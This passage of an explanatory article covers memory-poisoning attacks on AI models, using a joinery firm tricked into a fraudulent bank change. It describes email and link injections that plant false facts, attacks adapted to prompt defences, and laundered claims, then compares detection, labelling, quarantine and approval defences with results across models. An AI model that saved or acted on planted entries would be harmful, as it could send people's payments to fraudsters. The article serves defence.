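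Checking for contradictions can detect a change but can't tell whether the new information is false. That may still be enough for bank details, because suppliers rarely change banks. A rule that flagged every change would catch any false number that replaced a stored one. If one change in 20 were fraudulent, 5% of the alarms would be real, which is close to PromptArmor's 6%, but PromptArmor also misses some attacks. The rule would work whether the false number came from conversation or from content the assistant read, but it couldn't help with a new supplier whose number the firm has never stored.

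Attacks are harder to detect from unusual patterns of requests. Software could look for MINJA's repeated, ever shorter requests, but *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites research in which behavioural detectors that were accurate in offline tests almost always raised false alarms on honest use that followed the same pattern. For example, a doctor who gets a poor answer and keeps simplifying the question might look like an attacker.

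Prefilled links are an exception among attacks through conversation, because the prompt exists as content before it becomes the user's message. Microsoft has published searches that decode the prompt in a link's address and look for any of seven words. One of these, "future", is common enough to cause false alarms, since a link that asks about the future of timber prices would match. Microsoft suggests applying the same logic to browser history and web traffic logs, which would also cover buttons that people click on websites. A match shows only that someone received or clicked a link, so the firm would still have to check the assistant's memory for an entry that nobody remembers creating.

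Outside content gives the defender two further advantages. Software can scan it before the assistant reads it, as Pulipaka and colleagues' scanner does. A company that handles many people's email can also compare what they receive. Microsoft made this kind of comparison when it reviewed promotional links, and the repeated "remember" instructions from different companies pointed to a shared tactic. The joinery firm couldn't have done this because it sees only its own inbox. Comparison also works less well when attackers write each email afresh or send it to only a handful of firms, as they may with a notice about one timber supplier's bank account.

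## Preventing false entries and limiting what they can do

Detectors miss many plain false facts, so the joinery firm also needs defences that work without recognising an attack. Xie and colleagues distinguish controls on what may enter memory, when a stored entry may reach the model again, and how much it may influence what the model does. The firm could stop the assistant from saving the fraudster's account number, keep the number out of the later session, or prevent a payment to it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) notes that OWASP now lists memory poisoning as risk ASI06. In the tests for the benchmark *MemPoison*, no type of defence worked at every stage, so the firm needs more than one.

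### Telling the model what not to save

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that add text to the prompt when the model itself writes to memory:

- *Basic hardening* adds a few warnings to the end of the system prompt. They tell the model to treat instructions in outside content as data, and not to update memory from such content alone unless the user confirms.
- *Optimised hardening* replaces those warnings with a longer text. A program refined it over many rounds by trying it on attacks and on honest requests to save something.
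- *Spotlighting* puts markers around the document and a reminder after it.
- The *combined* defence uses basic hardening and spotlighting together.

The researchers then repeated their search for an attack template, this time with access to the defended prompt, so that the attacker could adapt to the defense. The table gives write rates for false memories about what the assistant says, first for the original attack and then for the adapted one.

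| Model | No defence (original attack only) | Basic hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8%, 93.2% | 0%, 2.6% | 69.6%, 84.0% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6%, 90.4% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 4.6%, 4.8% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0%, 6.6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.2% |
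| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6%, 98.8% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4%, 96.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

The three stronger defences almost completely protected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Optimised hardening also seemed to protect the other four models, but when the attacker adapted, the write rate on Kimi K2.6 rose to 64.6%. The combined defence worked much better on Kimi but left the write rate on DeepSeek V4 Pro above 50%. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test optimised hardening together with spotlighting, a combination that might have protected more of the models.

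Even the results for the adapted attacks may be too optimistic. In several cases the adapted attack did worse than the original, so the search didn't always find the best attack, and a fraudster who kept trying might do better.

All four defences address only the content route. Even with the optimised text, under which the assistant accepts only requests the user types, a deceived joiner can still ask it to remember the fraudster's number. The text also instructs the model not to mention any injection it finds, so the bookkeeper would get a normal summary and not learn that someone had sent the firm a hostile email.

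Pulipaka and colleagues checked whether users could still save things under both kinds of hardening. They gave each model 70 direct requests to remember something about the user. The models wrote to memory in 839 of 840 runs, and the saved entry matched the request in 95.1%. None of the requests came with a document, so the test doesn't cover requests to remember something from one, such as the delivery terms in a supplier's email. It also doesn't measure what users lose when the assistant stops saving useful facts unprompted, as the optimised text requires.

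### Isolation and quarantine

A stronger approach keeps outside text away from the main agent. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts a separate worker for each tool call. If the call fetches an email, the worker reads it in its own context and gives the main agent only values that fit a format set in advance. Ordinary code checks the format.

With the defence, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time on AgentDojo and 4.25% on ASB, two prompt-injection benchmarks. With isolation but none of the system's other checks, the rate was 2.19%. The agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 63.54% without it.

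Wen and colleagues use "memory" to mean the context window during one task, so these figures don't measure how often entries are written to persistent memory. The same design should still help there if the memory manager sees only what the workers return, because the format has no place for a hidden command to save something. However, a false account number with the right number of digits would fit the format.

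*PerMIT* (2026) uses a form of quarantine that deals with this. The system stores outside text but marks it as untrusted and withholds it from the main model. If the user reads the text and confirms it, the software copies exactly what it displayed into a new, trusted entry and leaves the untrusted original in place. The exact copy prevents a model from turning "may have changed banks" into "has changed banks" after the bookkeeper has approved it, but the bookkeeper can still approve a false number.

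### Source labels at retrieval

Software can also label outside content with its source when saving it, and use the label when it retrieves the entry. Motwani compared three setups in the simulated back-office assistant: no labels, labels the model could see, and labels the software enforced. With enforcement, an untrusted entry could not start an action, and the user had to approve any untrusted value before an action used it. The table shows the share of 150 planted items that later caused a wrong action.

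| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the label was enough for four models but not for Llama or GPT-6.1 Terra. In all 990 cases where a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one, it chose the trusted one. Llama failed when no trusted entry was available, acting on an untrusted one in 347 of 349 such cases. At the joinery firm, a label would therefore protect payments to the timber supplier as long as the true number was still in memory. Protecting payments to a new supplier would depend on the choice of model or on enforcement.

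The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better against labels that were shown to the model but not enforced. The enforced rules don't depend on how the text is worded, but they do require the software to record its source correctly. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), checking each entry's source when it was admitted cut injection success from about 80% to zero, though attackers who forged an entry's origin regained some of that success.

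*AgentKernel* (2026) describes a trade-off in how much text one label covers. If a single webpage makes everything from its session untrusted, no untrusted text is labelled as trusted, but most of the memory becomes unusable. Labelling each entry separately keeps more of it usable, but an attacker can write text that obscures which source supports which claim.

Some systems use an entry's source to rank it instead of restricting it. In *Utility Under Attack*, the software added a score for trusted sources to a score for the entry's similarity to the question. At the original setting, the source score could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false entries gained 0.32 by imitating the wording of likely questions, so the defence made no measurable difference.

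A larger source score raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0% when most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of the entries it needed for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. This would often happen at a joinery firm, because suppliers send delivery dates and prices by email. The paper suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted entries instead, but includes no implementation.

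An assistant needs to know an entry's source and can't rely only on how convincing the entry sounds. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that an injection earned high trust because its content sounded confident. Its remedy is to score the source and the content separately and use the lower score, so that a well-written email gets no more trust than its sender deserves.

Expiry limits how long a false entry can stay in memory. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that defences typically check an entry when the agent writes it and never reassess it. In Motwani's tests, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, which removed genuine facts along with planted ones. A value the user has approved no longer expires, so if the user carelessly approves the fraudster's number, it could stay in memory indefinitely.

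### Facts without standing instructions

A simple rule would let an assistant save facts from outside content but never instructions for future sessions. For example, the assistant could record that an email gives a new account number, but not that it should stop making confirmation calls.

This rule addresses the less successful kind of attack. On four of the six models Motwani tested, planted instructions to send material to an outside address never worked, even with no defence. On five of the six, planting a value for a detail the user had never given worked in 44% to 100% of cases. Xie and colleagues also found that false facts succeeded more often than attempts to change actions. Facts and instructions can also be hard to tell apart, because "the supplier no longer takes confirmation calls" is worded as a fact but has the effect of an instruction.

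Facts therefore need a check before they lead to an action. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, ties an entry's authority to its original source. If the assistant summarises an untrusted email, the summary stays untrusted however harmless it sounds. Before a payment, the software looks at where the account number came from:

1. If no untrusted entry supplied it, the payment can proceed.
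2. If one did, at least two independent trusted sources must confirm the number, such as the firm's own supplier register and the bank. Two copies of the same webpage don't count.
3. Otherwise, the user must approve that particular payment. The approval covers one account and one amount, and it lapses if either changes.

Louck compared this with other types of defence on eight models. In a laundered attack, the false claim passes through the assistant's own summary or a trusted tool, or several untrusted sources appear to agree on it.

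| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what an entry derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Source tracking that assumes memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Authority tied to original source | 0% | 0% |

Louck built the benchmark and implemented the rival defences, so other researchers' versions of those defences might do better. Louck's defence allowed every legitimate action that had two trusted confirmations. When Louck removed that option in a related test, task success fell from 96% to 77%, because the agent could no longer act on genuine outside information.

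The defence doesn't cover the assistant's answers, so the joiner could still get the false number from the assistant and type it into a banking app. It also treats whatever the user says as trusted, so a number from the deceived joiner passes at step 1. The defence could still help in a group channel, because Louck counts another user's message as untrusted. The contractor's message about a new account would then need confirmation, if the software knew who had posted it.

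### A separate memory for security

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, give the agent a second set of notes that records only information relevant to security. Before each action, one component updates the notes and another uses them to approve or block the action:

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

mₜ is the current set of notes, M is the component that updates them, and sₜ₋₁ is the previous step, including any tool result and user message. The notes let the second component connect steps that look harmless individually.

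The defence cut the success rate of one attack, in which a hostile user builds up a series of tool calls, from 100% to 8.3%. It stopped every attempt in a test of repeated injections from outside content. But Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from the threats they address, so these results don't show how well the defence would protect the joinery firm. To do so, the notes would have to last from the session with the email to the session with the payment, and the component writing them would have to treat an ordinary bank notice as worth recording. The researchers also acknowledge that an agent's behaviour can indirectly influence the notes.

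### Asking the user to approve each entry

An assistant could show the user every proposed entry and save nothing without approval. This would stop the silent memory writes that Zhang and colleagues made by email, as long as the software enforces the rule rather than relying on the model to ask. If the assistant reads an email while the bookkeeper is away, the entry can wait until the bookkeeper returns. Approval would also help with the timber merchant's button, because the joiner would see the preference hidden in the request for a summary.

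Frequent requests make approval less careful. Motwani cites field studies of browser warnings in which users often clicked through, and an argument by Mitchell and colleagues that repeated requests from agents wear down the scrutiny they depend on. To estimate the effect, Motwani varied how often a simulated user approved a bad request:

| Chance of approving a planted value | Llama 4 Maverick, attack success | GPT-6.1 Terra, attack success |
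|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 15.3% | 4.0% |

The other models rarely or never triggered these requests, because they usually asked the user for the missing detail instead. Asking is less safe in practice than in this test, where the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real bookkeeper might copy the number from the fraudster's email, and the assistant would then trust it.

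Approval means the fraudster has to convince the bookkeeper that the new number is genuine, rather than get a command past the model. Invoice fraud worked the same way before AI assistants. Approval helps even less when the joiner already believes the number, because they will confirm it.

The request should show the new number, the old one and the source. Many saved facts never lead to an action, so asking only when an action first depends on an entry, as Motwani's software does, should produce fewer requests than asking about every write.

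### The call before payment

Suppose the firm's payment software holds any draft payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. The bookkeeper can add an account only after calling the supplier on a number from an old invoice. The table compares this defence with two of the earlier ones.

| How the false number arrives | Only a typed request can save it | User approves outside facts before use | Call before paying a new account |
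|---|---|---|---|
| An email contains a command to save it | Blocks the write on some models | The bookkeeper sees the number and its source | Reveals the fraud |
| The bookkeeper asks the assistant to remember what an email says | Allows the write | The bookkeeper sees the number and its source | Reveals the fraud |
| The bookkeeper pastes the email and asks the assistant to remember it | Allows the write | No request, because the text counts as the user's | Reveals the fraud |
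| The joiner passes on a fraudster's number and asks the assistant to remember it | Allows the write | No request | Reveals the fraud |

The call works on both routes because it checks the account number regardless of who supplied it. In the HERMES tests by Dash and colleagues, about 27% of attempts to plant a plain false fact changed the agent's later behaviour. If the bookkeeper made the call properly nine times in ten, a similar attack would lead to a payment in about 2.7% of attempts (27% × 0.1).

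The rule has to be in the payment software, because a poisoned procedure could remove it from the assistant's memory. For a new supplier with no old invoice, the firm would need another independent source, such as a signed contract.

Many false entries never go through a check like this. If the assistant recommends the timber merchant because of a planted preference, the joiner has no single fact to verify and may not suspect anything.

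### The cost to usefulness

People ask assistants to remember what a document says, and an agent that saves facts freely has more information to use in later sessions. Blocking every memory entry based on outside content would remove much of that benefit.

Saving memories cautiously also doesn't reliably separate true facts from false ones. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts in Motwani's outside documents, but it saved something from 37 of 50 plainly worded documents with planted content. Motwani also cites Cerruti and colleagues, who found that filtering memories by source reduced unauthorised actions but cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

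Restricting what an entry can do interferes less with ordinary requests. With no attacker present, every model in Motwani's tests completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user when labels were enforced, compared with 89% to 100% without a defence. The reduction came mainly from 15 genuine facts that had arrived from outside. Each required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it, affecting about 14% of the 105 requests that had a known right answer. After that, the assistant could use the fact freely.

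The amount of checking people have to do therefore depends on how many outside facts the assistant acts on, not on how many requests it handles. At the joinery firm, the assistant could save delivery dates and prices from every email without interrupting anyone. The bookkeeper would have to make a phone call only when a supplier's account was new or had changed.
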